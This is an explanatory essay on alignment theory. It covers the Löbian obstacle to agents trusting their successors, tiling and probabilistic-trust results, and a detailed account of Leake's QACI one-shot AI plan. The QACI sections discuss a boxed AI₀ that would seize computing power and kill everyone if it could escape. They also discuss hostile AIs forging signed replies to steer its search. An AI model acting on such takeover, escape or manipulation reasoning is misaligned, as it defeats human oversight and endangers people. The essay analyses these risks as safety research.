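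You can check a very simple program by working out what it will do in every situation, but you can't do this for a program that is better at the task than you are. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, could not have predicted all its moves; otherwise, they could have played as well as it did. They still knew from its design that it would choose moves aimed at winning.

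In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares coined the title term for an agent's reasoning about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. They named it after Vernor Vinge, a writer who stressed how hard such machines would be to predict. Under what they call the Vingean principle, this reasoning must be abstract, like the programmers' knowledge of Deep Blue. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to planning a drive to a new city, where you plan the route but not your steps and trust your future self to manage the rest.

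Demski and Garrabrant treat this as part of a larger problem, robust delegation, in which an agent builds a more intelligent successor and wants it to serve the original goal reliably. The agent decides exactly what the successor will be but is less intelligent than it, a situation they compare to royal succession. They see two difficulties. The agent may not be able to write out exactly what it wants, and it can't insist on foreseeing everything, because delegating is only worthwhile if the successor can learn things and use skills that the agent lacks. Like Sourbut, they see no deep difference between building a successor that shares your goals and keeping your own goals the same.

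The one-shot formula hides this difficulty because it assumes unlimited calculation. To score an output that launches a successor, the program must work out everything the successor would do. A successor with 10 possible observations and four possible responses to each could follow any of 4¹⁰ policies, or about a million. With 20 observations, there are about a trillion. Demski and Garrabrant point out that choosing reactions to observations requires a much larger search than choosing an action, and that the less capable of the two agents has to do it.

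A program of limited power needs some other way to reach a conclusion about a successor, and most work on this problem has used formal proof. *New report* (2015), the announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of the paper by Fallenstein and Soares, quotes their admission that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. They thought proof was the best formal model of abstract reasoning available.

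### Deriving the obstacle

Let T be a formal theory, meaning a fixed list of axioms with rules for deriving theorems. ZFC, the standard theory of sets, is an example. Let Good(b) be the statement that action b leads to an acceptable future. The designer wants a cautious successor, one that takes action b only if it has found a proof of Good(b) in T. The first program also reasons in T and tries to approve this successor without knowing which b it will choose.

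1. By reading the successor's code, the first program proves: "if the successor does b, then T proves Good(b)."
2. It wants to prove: "if the successor does b, then Good(b)."
3. To get from one to the other, it needs, for every b: "if T proves Good(b), then Good(b)."

The third statement seems harmless, since anyone who uses T presumably believes its theorems. Löb's theorem shows that it is far from harmless. For any statement P, if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P. With □P standing for "T proves P", this is

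□(□P → P) → □P.

If P is Good(b) and T proves the third statement for every b, then T also proves Good(b) for every b, including the actions that wreck the world. The successor could then find a proof in favour of any action.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself, much as a quine does. Let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then P".

- Suppose T proves L. T can check its own proofs, so it also proves "T proves L". Putting this together with L, it proves P.
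- T can carry out the reasoning in the last step itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves P".
- We assumed that T proves "if T proves P, then P". So it proves "if T proves L, then P".
- That sentence is L. T has now proved L, and by the first step it proves P.

This argument does not depend on whether P is true. So if T proves only true statements, and at least one action is bad, T cannot prove the third statement for every b, and the first program cannot complete step 1. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this "Löbian obstacle" in 2013, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it builds successors that keep its important properties, as one tile repeats across a floor.

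*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes this obstacle in a model very close to a one-shot AI. The agent makes one observation and takes one action, which also determines what program will be in charge afterwards. It has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that suggests alternatives. Because the agent doesn't trust this component, it accepts a suggestion only if it comes with a proof in T that the suggestion's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. Otherwise, the agent takes the fallback.

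Suppose the component now suggests handing over to a successor of the same design. The successor will either take its own fallback or do something that T has proved to be no worse. To conclude that the successor will do no worse than its fallback, the agent needs to know that whatever T proves is true. If the designer adds this as an axiom, Löb's theorem lets T prove that every action is at least as good as the fallback. For example, if doing nothing is worth 0.6 and blowing up the laboratory is worth 0, T would prove that 0 is at least 0.6. If the designer leaves the axiom out, the agent cannot justify the handover and does nothing.

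### Ways out for a program that acts once

A one-shot AI needs to approve only one successor, so some remedies that fail for a long line of programs might be enough for it.

**Checking every action in advance.** Suppose the successor has ten possible actions, and the first program proves that nine are good and one is bad. It still has to prove that the successor won't take the bad one, which means proving that T does not prove that action good. But an inconsistent theory proves every statement, so a theory that proves that it can't prove some statement also proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind can't do that.

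The designer can avoid this problem by deleting the bad action from the successor's code. The first program can then approve the successor, but the successor's proofs no longer matter, because every action it could take has already passed the check. With Slepnev's register of 1,000 cells, the first program would have to check about 10³⁰¹ actions for each situation the successor might meet. Limiting the successor to proofs of at most a million symbols also makes the question finite, but the obvious way to answer it is to go through all those proofs, which means the first program does the successor's search itself.

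The first program can choose a successor that does not reason in T. For example, Slepnev's device for moving an unknown still life tells a block from a beehive, then fires one of two volleys. The first program can follow both cases to the end, so it doesn't need to rely on anyone's proofs.

This solution applies to more cases than the example suggests. T can prove that a sorting program puts every possible list in order, without knowing which lists it will get. It can also prove that a chess program will never make an illegal move, if the program checks each move against the rules. No one can predict the output in either case, and Löb's theorem is not an obstacle because neither program relies on the theorems of T being true. It becomes an obstacle when the successor's standard for acting is whatever T can prove.

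So a designer could look for a mechanical test such that T proves "every action that passes this test is good". The successor could then use any method, however clever, to find actions that pass. Such a test exists for whether a chess move is legal, but nobody has one for whether a future is good. A successor that can handle situations its makers never thought of would probably have to reason about them in some fairly general way.

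Löb's theorem applies when a theory is used to justify trusting its own proofs, so the first program can avoid the problem by reasoning in a stronger theory than its successor. Fallenstein and Soares describe a sequence of such theories that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had discussed. T₀ is ZFC, and each Tₙ₊₁ adds to Tₙ the axiom "if Tₙ proves φ, then φ" for every statement φ. If the first program reasons in T₁ and the successor in T₀, step 3 of the derivation is an axiom, and the first program can approve the successor.

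The first program halts after handing over to its successor, so it needs only one handover. The successor's weaker theory doesn't limit it much either. ZFC is enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics, and a fast program that searches for proofs in ZFC may be far more capable than a slow one with a stronger theory. The one-shot design's most important advantage, it seems to me, is that it gives the first program a way to approve a successor whose actions nobody can predict.

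The same problem arises when the successor tries to build a replacement. The successor reasons in T₀, so it can approve only a replacement that reasons in a weaker theory. The designer can start with a stronger theory, but as Fallenstein and Soares point out, an agent that starts at T₇ can rewrite itself only seven times before it reaches T₀. Each program in the line can also prove less than the one before, even though the AI is supposed to improve itself.

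The successor may run into the obstacle even if it never builds anything. Good(b) covers the whole future after b, including the successor's own later decisions, which will also depend on proofs in T₀. To prove that b is good, the successor has to trust those later proofs, but T₀ can't prove its own soundness. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of a MIRI workshop, describes a version of this called the AI suicide problem, in which most logical agents with a strong safety requirement want to destroy themselves because they can't prove that they will be safe in future. If every later decision uses up a rung, a successor that starts at rung one billion and makes one decision per second reaches the bottom in about 32 years.

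A designer could avoid this by having the successor judge each action separately, for instance by proving only that the action itself does no serious damage. The first program, reasoning in T₁, could then give a single proof that no action the successor takes will do such damage. But a series of harmless actions can still add up to a bad future, so this guarantee is weaker than the one the designer wanted.

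### Chains that do not run out

Fallenstein and Soares also report an ascending ladder, an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements, in which each theory can prove the next one reliable. An agent that uses them can justify any number of rewrites. However, Tₙ proves Tₙ₊₁ reliable only for statements claiming that something a computer can check holds at every time step. "The AI has not destroyed the world by time t, for any t" has this form, if the world is computable. If such a statement is false, there is a specific time step at which someone could show that it is false.

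They extend this to goals that give later steps less and less weight. Suppose each step yields at most 1 unit of utility and counts 0.9 times as much as the step before, so the total can't exceed 10. After 20 steps, the remaining steps can add at most about 1.2. If an action has earned 8 by then, its total can't exceed about 9.2. If the fallback would earn 9.3 by step 40, a finite calculation is enough to disprove the claim that the action is at least as good as the fallback. The drawback is that the goal must discount the future, and Tětek and colleagues found that discounting is what allows small errors of choice to grow.

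"The button will eventually get pressed" does not have the required form, because however long the button has gone unpressed, someone may still press it later. Goals like this lead to what Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it does nothing now, at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. The button gets pressed in both cases, so doing nothing seems acceptable. The agent reasons the same way at every step, so the button never gets pressed.

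A one-shot AI would have the same problem, because it could launch a copy of itself and halt, trusting the copy to press the button, and the copy could do the same. An agent that reasons in ZFC presses the button because it can't prove that its later self will. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as what resolves the paradox in ZFC, and warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

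*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* compares several designs that try to avoid both. Marcello's Waterfall, named after Herreshoff, is an infinite line of programs, each slightly different from its parent and able to trust its children, and the consistency waterfall is a modified version of it. Model polymorphism uses the fact that parent and child act at different times to let an agent trust an exact copy of itself for some of its goals.

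| Design | Gets past the Löbian obstacle | Avoids procrastination | Can leave itself unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcello's Waterfall | Yes | No | No |
| Consistency waterfall | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model polymorphism | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even model polymorphism has gaps. An agent that watches an exact copy of itself work out a hard decision in the same situation can't save time by doing what the copy did. In most of the designs, agents also can't rely on their records of past proofs. If an agent proves a difficult theorem, writes it down, and reads it a week later, it can infer that it once proved the theorem, but not that the theorem is true, because that would require the same forbidden step from "T proves P" to P.

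### Doubts about whether the obstacle matters

In the original argument, one agent trusts another if it can formally prove that the other's conclusions will be true. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a post on LessWrong, accepts Löb's theorem and the mathematics built on it but argues that this is the wrong definition of trust. Its objection is roughly that mathematicians trust their notebooks and rely on ZFC without first proving it sound. An agent likewise acts on more than it can prove, because it treats the theorems of T as true although T never proves that they are. On this view, if the other agent's theory is sound, acting on its theorems is enough.

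For a one-shot AI, this would mean a built-in rule such as "you may launch any successor that acts only on proofs in T". The rule is safe if T is sound, which the designer may have good reason to believe. But then the assurance comes from the designer, and the first program has proved nothing about this part of the successor's behaviour. The idea is also hard to make precise. Nik Weaver proposed an agent that acts on "T proves P", or "T proves that T proves P", and so on, as if it were P. This solves the notebook problem but, according to the workshop summary, does not remove the original obstacle. When the agent considers another program, it can show that the program had a proof with some number of these layers, but not how many.

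Another response is to stop asking for unlimited self-improvement. A commenter on Demski's 2024 post *Seeking Collaborators* preferred research that assumes a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm but lets everything below it become very powerful. This would suit a one-shot AI well. The first program could approve a successor that keeps the same method of checking actions and improves only its knowledge and its skill at finding actions. The successor could never replace the checker with a better one, so the designer would have to get the checker right at the start.

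The difficulty also arises outside theories like ZFC. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, finds it in the most popular axioms for logics of knowledge and belief, which economists and philosophers use to model rational agents, and presents two sets of axioms that avoid it. Löb's theorem can also sometimes help an agent trust its successors. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes a line of agents that can quit, continue or explode, and in some versions a Löb-style argument shows that continuing is safe. But the trust fails if an agent has to consider exploding before it has correctly worked out what continuing would lead to, so the result depends on the order of the search, as it did for the agent choosing between $5 and $10.

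### Probabilities in place of proofs

Paul Christiano tried replacing proof with probability, in work that Yudkowsky presented in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. An agent that is only 99% sure of its own reasoning might avoid Löb's theorem, which concerns what a theory proves outright. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't show that a probabilistic agent would trust its successors. Christiano's system turned out to have almost the same procrastination paradox as the systems based on proof.

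Twelve years later, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketched some positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. They define one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other. They study the two versions of updateless decision theory and assume that the world is "fair", meaning that it rewards an agent for what it does and not for how it thinks. For example, a world that punished programs for being written in C++ would be unfair.

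UDT1.1 chooses its whole policy at once. Suppose a robot using it considers rewiring itself with a soldering iron. It could instead choose a policy of only pretending to use the iron and then behaving exactly as the rewired robot would have. In a fair world the two policies are worth the same, so the robot never strictly prefers to rewire itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because a single calculation determines the whole policy and no agent has to trust a later one. A one-shot AI with unlimited computing power would get its guarantee in the same trivial way.

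Their best result is for UDT1.0, which chooses one response at a time. The agent doesn't know what it will do later, only that it will choose by the same rule. Under several further assumptions, this is enough for it not to interfere with its later choices.

One of these assumptions is very strong. The agent must not underestimate how good its later choice will be, even though it doesn't know what that choice is. Suppose a chess program can commit now to a reply that wins 60% of the time, or leave the reply open. The best reply wins 80% of the time, but the program hasn't yet worked out which it is. The program leaves the reply open if it values that option at 80%, but if it values it at only 50%, it commits to the 60% reply and gives up 20 percentage points. Demski and colleagues concede that this assumption almost violates the Vingean principle.

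A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the estimate to fall short by up to ε. The agent may then prefer a modification, but by no more than ε. The chess program's estimate is 30 points too low, and it prefers committing itself by 10 points, which is less than the error. But for the agent to come to trust itself, the error must shrink towards zero as the agent learns, for all possible modifications together.

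These theorems don't yet cover one-shot AIs. They allow a modification to change only one of the agent's responses, whereas a one-shot AI determines every response its successor will make. Demski and colleagues expect they can relax this limit, but not remove it for agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it will never have seen all the consequences. A one-shot AI makes a permanent change of this kind when it launches its successor and halts, and it sees none of the consequences.

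The results also assume that the agent can put probabilities on the outcomes of calculations it hasn't finished, including its own. The most developed account of how to do this is logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. It builds on an old test of rational belief. Suppose you think there is a 60% chance that a very large number is prime and a 60% chance that it isn't. A bookmaker can sell you two bets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if the number is prime and one that pays $1 if it isn't. You spend $1.20 and get back $1 either way.

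The usual version of the test requires that no bookmaker can ever find a set of bets that you would accept and are bound to lose money on overall. Beliefs about mathematics can't meet this standard, because a bookmaker who has done a longer calculation can always find such bets. Logical induction requires only that your beliefs not be *easy* to exploit, where a strategy is easy if it is short to describe and quick to compute. Beliefs that meet this weaker standard have many good properties, some of which concern an agent's reasoning about itself, the kind of reasoning the tiling results need.

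Demski and colleagues also list what it leaves out. It doesn't support a suitable version of updateless decision theory. Martín Soto and Demski tried to add one, but they don't consider the result very good, and it has no tiling theorem. The agent also can't yet reason about its own state of belief as one possibility among others, because at any moment it has probabilities for only finitely many statements, and a statement describing all of those probabilities would be much longer than any of those statements. Sam Eisenstat has an unpublished method for dealing with this, but other problems remain.

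Such an agent's beliefs can be almost anything before it has done much calculation. This is a problem for an updateless agent, which is supposed to act on the beliefs it started with. A one-shot AI has an advantage because it needs no observations and can keep calculating for as long as its hardware is undisturbed. But logical induction only guarantees reliable beliefs in the long run. It doesn't guarantee that the agent's beliefs about a particular successor will be reliable by any specific time, and the first program must eventually stop calculating and launch that successor.

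## QACI, a one-shot design worked out in detail

In Leake's QACI plan, the first program makes its best guess at the answer to a mathematical problem, outputs it and halts. It doesn't have to prove anything about its successor. QACI stands for "question-answer counterfactual interval", and Leake explained it in 2023 through a dialogue between characters from the anime series *Neon Genesis Evangelion*. Julia Persson, a colleague at the research organisation Orthogonal, helped with the full mathematical version, *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*. It defines the problem in detail but leaves blank the program meant to solve it.

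### From a score to a command

The first program, AI₀, takes a mathematical expression as its only input. The expression describes an action-scoring function, which gives each possible output of the program a score from 0 to 1. An output is a string of bits, and the designers decide beforehand how to use it, such as by running it as a Linux command. AI₀ searches for the output with the highest score, returns the best one it can find and halts. The designers then use that output as planned.

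A single command can start a whole program, so Leake expects AI₀ to "almost certainly" build and launch a better AI, called AI₁. Unlike a one-shot AI, AI₁ has to keep observing and acting, and improve itself, all without losing its goal. An earlier post, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, mentions a simpler possibility, in which the command runs the same AI again with different inputs.

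Slepnev's formula also scores each output, but it calculates the score from a utility function that the designer writes. In QACI, the designers instead write an expression that stands for whatever scoring function a particular person would produce after long thought.

No computer could evaluate this expression exactly, because it refers to the entire history of the universe. Leake replies that people make good guesses about such things all the time. For example, you can guess whether a boy you know is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the Pope's uncle, even though an exact answer would require computing the universe from its beginning up to that boy. An AI more intelligent than people should guess at least as well.

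### One query, from question to score

Suppose a researcher's computer generates a file of random bits one Monday, several gigabytes long, and she reads it immediately. She plans to ignore the file if it looks like noise. If it contains a message, she will spend up to a week writing a reply and save it in a second file, marked so that a search can recognise it. In reality the file is noise, so she never writes a reply.

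Later, the designers launch AI₀. Its expression refers to a world just like ours up to that Monday, except that the random file is replaced with one that reads "return a good scoring of actions", followed by zeros. In that world, the researcher notices the message and spends her week writing a formula that scores actions. AI₀ has to guess what she would have written and which command her formula would score highest. To use made-up numbers, her formula might give 0.5 to a command that does nothing, 0.9 to one that launches a carefully designed AI₁, and 0.2 to one that launches a faster AI₁ with no checks on how it redesigns itself. If AI₀ guesses well, it returns the command that launches the carefully designed AI₁.

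An AI that questions a living person could try to manipulate them into giving an answer that makes its job easy. The researcher's week is over before AI₀ starts, so nothing AI₀ does can change what she would have written. The designers also choose the question, so AI₀ can't pick one that would confuse her.

A week is a short time to decide what should happen to the world, so Leake lets the researcher reply with a formula that contains another question. She can write, in effect, "use whatever I would reply if the file contained these notes", and the next interval begins on the same Monday with the notes in the file. A chain of 500 intervals gives her almost ten years of work. Every interval starts with the same person in the same state of mind, so her values can't drift across the chain as they might over ten years of ordinary life. Only the notes pass from one interval to the next, though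 a persuasive mistake in them could spread.

She could also have an accident during one of the weeks. If each interval has a 1% chance of producing nothing useful, a single chain of 500 has less than a 1% chance of reaching the end. Leake proposes running several intervals side by side at each stage, so that later ones can ignore a failed reply. If three run at each stage and their failures are independent, the chance of finishing rises to about 99.95%. Accidents may well be independent, but errors of judgment probably aren't, because the same person is making them.

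The notes can even include the answer to a question no computer could settle in general, such as whether a given program will ever halt. This is possible because the expression only has to describe the answer, which AI₀ then has to guess.

A commenter on LessWrong pointed out a logical problem with letting replies refer to other replies. The researcher might answer a yes-or-no question with "the opposite of whatever I would reply to this question", which has no consistent value. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that a language of this kind can't define truth for its own statements, so the researcher's formulas must use a weaker language than the one that defines the plan. The commenter suggested a series of versions, each able to refer only to earlier ones, like the ladder of theories that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed. This might not restrict the researcher much, since Leake imagines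 the intervals as a network without loops, and the designers could provide more levels than the researcher is likely to need.

### Finding the right Monday

The expression contains only mathematics, so it can't refer to the researcher by name and has to identify her among all the universes that a computer could in principle simulate. The random file makes this possible, because a file of that length is very unlikely to occur elsewhere by chance.

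The expression locates the file in a universe using pairs of programs, f and g. Program f splits a complete state of the universe into the file and everything else. Program g combines a different file of the same length with everything else to make a new state of the universe. In the Game of Life, f might read the file from the cells of a computer's memory, and g might set those cells to encode a question.

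Many pairs of programs could do this, and some would do it badly. An f that contained its own copy of the file would "find" it anywhere. A careless g might change the researcher as well as the file. Leake and Persson therefore give each location a weight, which in simplified form is

L = K(f, g) · δ(ω) · average over b′ of S(b′) / R(b′).

- K(f, g) is larger for simpler pairs of programs.
- ω is the state of the universe in which f finds the file, and δ(ω) is the weight of that state, which is larger for states closer in time to the starting point of the search.
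- b′ is any file that g might put in place of the original.
- S(b′) measures how much history the altered universe shares with the original one.
- R(b′) is the number of steps that g takes to make the replacement and f takes to read it back.

Under QACI's suggested measure of simplicity, each extra bit in a program divides its weight by four. A program that contains a one-gigabyte file is about eight billion bits longer than it needs to be, so its weight is practically zero. For each pair of programs, QACI counts only the states with the largest δ, which favours the first place where the file appears.

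The weight δ also has to fall as a universe goes on, because otherwise the weights of infinitely many steps could not add up to 1. Leake makes the weight of the n-th step of computation proportional to 1/n², so the thousandth step gets about one part in 1.6 million. If the weight halved at every step instead, the thousandth would get about one part in 10³⁰¹, and a universe as old as ours would hardly count. A commenter found the choice of 1/n² arbitrary. Leake more or less concedes this in a dialogue, since other powers would also work and 2 is merely a simple one.

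Replies need a further safeguard, because the search would otherwise return whichever strings are easiest to find. The researcher adds a signature of 2³¹ bits, about 268 megabytes, which she calculates from her reply and the question. Leake and Persson want this calculation to be feasible for people but infeasible for AI₀ or program f. Otherwise, either one could produce signed replies that nobody wrote. They suggest a calculation that needs a quantum computer, with AI₀ restricted to an ordinary one.

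The expression also contains two large, fixed bodies of data, which Leake and Persson call observations. The designers collect the first before generating the random file and the second afterwards, but before launching AI₀. The data might include Wikipedia, a language model, AI₀'s own code and an explanation of the plan. Because the data is fixed in the expression, AI₀ doesn't receive it as a stream of input.

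### The main formula

The expression combines these parts into one score for each action. If it averages the scoring functions, which is the simplest of the options that Leake and Persson consider, the formula is

Score(a) = Σ_h W(h) · Σ_u N(u given h) · u(a), where

W(h) = P(α) · K(ξ) · L₁ · L₂ · L_q.

- a is an action that AI₀ could return.
- h is one complete hypothesis about which universe contains the researcher and where the files are in it.
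- α is the starting state of that universe, including its laws, and P(α) is its prior probability.
- ξ is information that all the searches can share, such as how a laptop stores its memory in physical matter. K(ξ) is larger if this information is simpler.
- L₁, L₂ and L_q are the weights of the locations that h gives for the first observation, the second observation and the random file.
- u is a scoring function that the researcher might supply, and u(a) is the score it gives to a.
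- N(u given h) is the share of the replies found under h that evaluate to u. The shares add up to 1.

A hypothesis counts only if it places the random file before the second observation. The shares add up to 1 so that a universe isn't penalised just because the researcher's reply is hard to find there. AI₀ then returns the highest-scoring action it can find.

This has the same form as Slepnev's one-shot formula, with the hypothesis h in place of the possible world w and W(h) in place of the prior P(w). But the last factor here is the researcher's opinion of the action, while in Slepnev's formula it is the utility of what would happen after the action.

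### Whether AI₀ cares about the world

The dialogue describes AI₀'s aim in two ways that seem to conflict. When Leake first introduces the one-shot design, AI₀ looks for the action that would maximise utility in our world, so it will understand that AI₁ needs to protect its goal and improve itself safely. A few pages later, Leake drops the utility function, and AI₀ "is not being told to care about the world it's in". It only tries to solve a mathematical problem, and doesn't need to know that the problem refers to the world around it.

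On the first description, AI₀ is the kind of one-shot AI that Nesov described. The argument from one decision then applies to it, but still depends on the same premises.

On the second description, AI₀ has no goal for the world to pass on. It will give AI₁ a stable goal only if the researcher's formula scores commands that do so higher. As an example with invented numbers, suppose AI₀ can choose between two commands.

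| Command | Value of AI₁'s first year | Value of AI₁'s whole future |
|---|---|---|
| Launch a fast AI₁ whose goal later drifts | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Launch a slower AI₁ that keeps its goal | 0.90 | 0.80 |

If the researcher's formula covers only the first year, AI₀ will launch the fast successor even if it predicts the drift perfectly, because nothing in the problem makes the drift a disadvantage.

The two descriptions agree if the researcher writes the right kind of formula. Her reply can refer to the universe α and to her own place in it, so she could score each command by the expected utility of the whole future that follows. AI₀ would then choose the same command as if it cared about the world, although its only goal would still be the score. Leake and Persson considered requiring her to return a utility function but saw no benefit in it. Scoring actions leaves her more freedom, for example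 to favour a command that builds a cautious assistant, which then asks people what they want.

This freedom means that AI₀ no longer guarantees a stable goal by itself. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* acknowledges this, and proposes to leave both the choice of decision theory and the problems of an agent inside its own world to the person in the interval. Much of the difficulty therefore goes to the researcher, rather than to the successor as the old objection to one-shot AI claims. She has far more time than a real designer would, but she still has to find out what makes a successor trustworthy, and AI₀ has to guess what she would find.

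### Hostile hypotheses

The formula includes replies from anything the search mistakes for the researcher. Leake separates two kinds of mistake. In the first, the search finds something meaningless, such as a pattern of particles that matches the file by chance. Meaningless replies favour no particular action, so Leake hopes that the genuine ones will outweigh them. The earlier sketch removes some of this noise by asking which of two actions is better, then asking again with the order reversed. A location that always returns the first action would give one reply in favour of each, and the two would cancel out.

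In the second kind of mistake, another AI deliberately misleads the search. A powerful AI, in our future or in another universe, might work out that AI₀ will run this search. It could then fill its surroundings with copies of the file and signed replies that serve its own goals. If the search found enough of those, the hostile AI would influence our world without acting on it directly.

A critic on LessWrong guessed that hostile hypotheses might have 5% of the weight, and worried that averaging would let them affect every decision. The table applies the 5% figure to three invented commands.

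| Command | Researcher's score (weight 95%) | Hostile score (weight 5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch the AI₁ she prefers | 0.90 | 0 | 0.855 |
| Launch nearly the same AI₁, altered to do the hostile AI a favour | 0.86 | 1 | 0.867 |
| Launch the hostile AI itself | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |

AI₀ chooses the second command, so the hostile AI gets its favour and the researcher loses 0.04 by her own scoring. If hostile hypotheses have a share w of the weight, the chosen command scores at most w/(1 − w) below her favourite, which is about 0.053 when w is 5%. When w reaches a half, the limit is 1, which no longer rules out any loss.

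The critic's alternative was to pick one hypothesis at random and follow it completely. This gives a 95% chance of running the researcher's favourite command and a 5% chance of launching the hostile AI. Averaging looks better here if the researcher scores disasters far below acceptable outcomes and hostile hypotheses have a small share of the weight, though nobody knows how large that share would be.

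Leake has several ways to reduce it. The search prefers the earliest signed reply after the question, so a reply forged by an AI that appears later should come too late to be chosen. The two observations make it harder to mistake another universe for ours. Leake and Persson also consider replacing the average with Rose, a bargaining rule from the researcher known as Diffractor, which should make it harder for one scoring function to gain by threatening another. Leake hopes that the people in the intervals will find a decision theory that deals with whatever is left.

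These defences have gaps that Leake lists as open problems. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a random process occurs in some branch of the universe, so an alien AI that generated files at random would produce the right one in some branch. For a one-gigabyte file, that branch would have a weight of only about one in 2 to the power of eight billion. Leake isn't sure whether such an AI could achieve a higher weight, and wants someone who knows more physics to look at the question.

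Someone might also launch a hostile AI during the researcher's week, in time to forge her reply. The dialogue offers no solution to this. The danger may be smaller than it sounds, because each interval replays a week that actually passed without such a launch. The replay differs mainly in the researcher's file, so the main new risk is something she does because of it. In comments on the Alignment Forum, Leake said that the user has to be careful about which computations to run. The people in the intervals could avoid computations that need a lot of computing power, or wait for proofs that these were safe.

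### Keeping AI₀ in its box

AI₀'s only goal is to find a high-scoring answer, and more computing power would help it find one. Leake says that AI₀ would take over the world and kill everyone to get more of it if it could. The designers therefore have to block every side channel, so that the command is AI₀'s only way to affect anything.

The one-shot design helps with this. AI₀ can use extra computing power only until it returns its answer, so it gains nothing by returning a command that seizes computers for its own use. The dangerous period is the run itself, but the run may be long because AI₀ has a very hard problem to work on.

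Leake argues that this is still an easier target than an AI whose every effect on the world is good. The designers need a program that sincerely tries to solve a mathematical problem and a box that contains it while it works, and neither exists yet. Leake's list of unfinished work includes designing the box, or making AI₀ avoid harmful side effects so that it wouldn't try to escape.

### The power needed at the start

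A commenter on the dialogue objected that the plan demands so much of AI₀ that it would have to be strongly superintelligent to work at all. The commenter wanted a system with a "capabilities dial" that people could turn up just enough to deal with the immediate danger. Such a system might be only slightly more intelligent than people. It could use biotechnology or computer security to prevent a catastrophe, and leave the harder problems for later. AI₀ has to solve the harder problems first, because its only action is to launch the system that will do everything else.

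Leake's argument about guessing is only a partial reply. It relies partly on the claim that a capable AI should do at least as well as people would, because it could always ask them for help. But AI₀ runs in a sealed box without input, so it can't ask anyone and has only the data in the observations. Leake considered letting it look things up on the internet as part of the expression, but thought security concerns probably ruled this out.

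The harmless command in the earlier example suggests a crude way to set AI₀'s computing power. If the researcher gives doing nothing a score of 0.5, a weak AI₀ should choose it whenever it expects every ambitious command to score less. The designers could then increase its computing power in stages until it chose something else. This works only if AI₀ accurately judges how reliable its guesses are. An overconfident AI₀ could launch a bad successor at the first stage where it acted, and the designers would have no chance to reduce its computing power again.

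Another commenter asked whether AI₀ could aim for a good enough result instead of the best one, because an all-out search might exploit a mistake in the score. Aiming for a good enough result would make this less likely, but it would also leave more freedom for a rival process inside the search to influence the result, like the paperclipper a commenter imagined in Slepnev's program.

A comment on *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change* proposed trying the method on easier problems first, such as building an AI that makes as much diamond as possible. That goal is easy to state in words but hard to define mathematically. Success there would show that the expression can refer to things in the real world, but not that AI₀ can guess the result of ten years of a person's thought.

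### Whose values the score would follow

The designers have to choose one person, or a few, to sit at the computer that Monday. Leake thinks a reasonable person, asked what the world should be like, would describe a process that lets people reflect on their values and settle their conflicts. They wouldn't impose personal tastes, for example by making everyone watch the most popular television show of 2023. Leake sees the plan as a way to carry out coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

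A critic on LessWrong asked what would happen if the person lacked good values, or had them but made a terrible mistake, and gave Mao Zedong as an example. A supporter of the plan was about 60% confident that nearly everyone would reach similar values if they were rational enough, and said that alignment researchers tend to be altruistic. The critic replied that people had thought the same of Sam Bankman-Fried before FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he founded, collapsed. The critic did not even trust his own long reflection, because someone with control over the universe might not keep the values of someone in an ordinary society. He preferred to design a social process that most people could trust and make the AI follow it.

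The researcher could choose such a process in her reply, so the plan doesn't exclude the critic's solution. But she would have to want it, and the designers would have to know beforehand that she would. Leake holds that people's most basic values should never change. He admits, though, that real people aren't coherent enough to have fixed basic values, and that they often confuse these values with the means to other ends. Restarting the same person each week stops her values from drifting, but it also means that all 500 versions of her share any fault she had on that Monday, such as overconfidence.

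### What became of the plan and of Orthogonal

In *Orthogonal*, Leake announced the organisation as a non-profit based in Europe, with QACI as its main agenda. LessWrong's list of *agent foundations* posts dates the announcement to 19 April 2023. Leake expected significant progress within "months to years", hoped to run a fellowship if funding allowed, and had several researchers who intended to work full time. Leake also promised to keep updating *the QACI alignment plan*, an index of the research.

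In a discussion on LessWrong, Leake said that a simpler version, QACI 2, might appear soon. It would drop the random file and identify the researcher as whoever was using the computer that runs the AI. It is unclear whether Leake ever published it. In April 2026, it was not among the posts at the top of Leake's LessWrong page (username carado). In the first post on that page, Leake returned to the problem of hostile hypotheses and called it a strong crux in designing a goal for an AI.

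In March 2026, Leake's Alignment Forum profile still listed Leake as co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, and Orthogonal's donation page was online, but neither shows whether anyone was still working on QACI. The lack of published results is only weak evidence that the work had stopped, because Orthogonal never meant to publish all of it. The founding announcement proposed unlisted posts as a reasonable default, and Leake asked people with ideas for building AI₀ to share them only in private.

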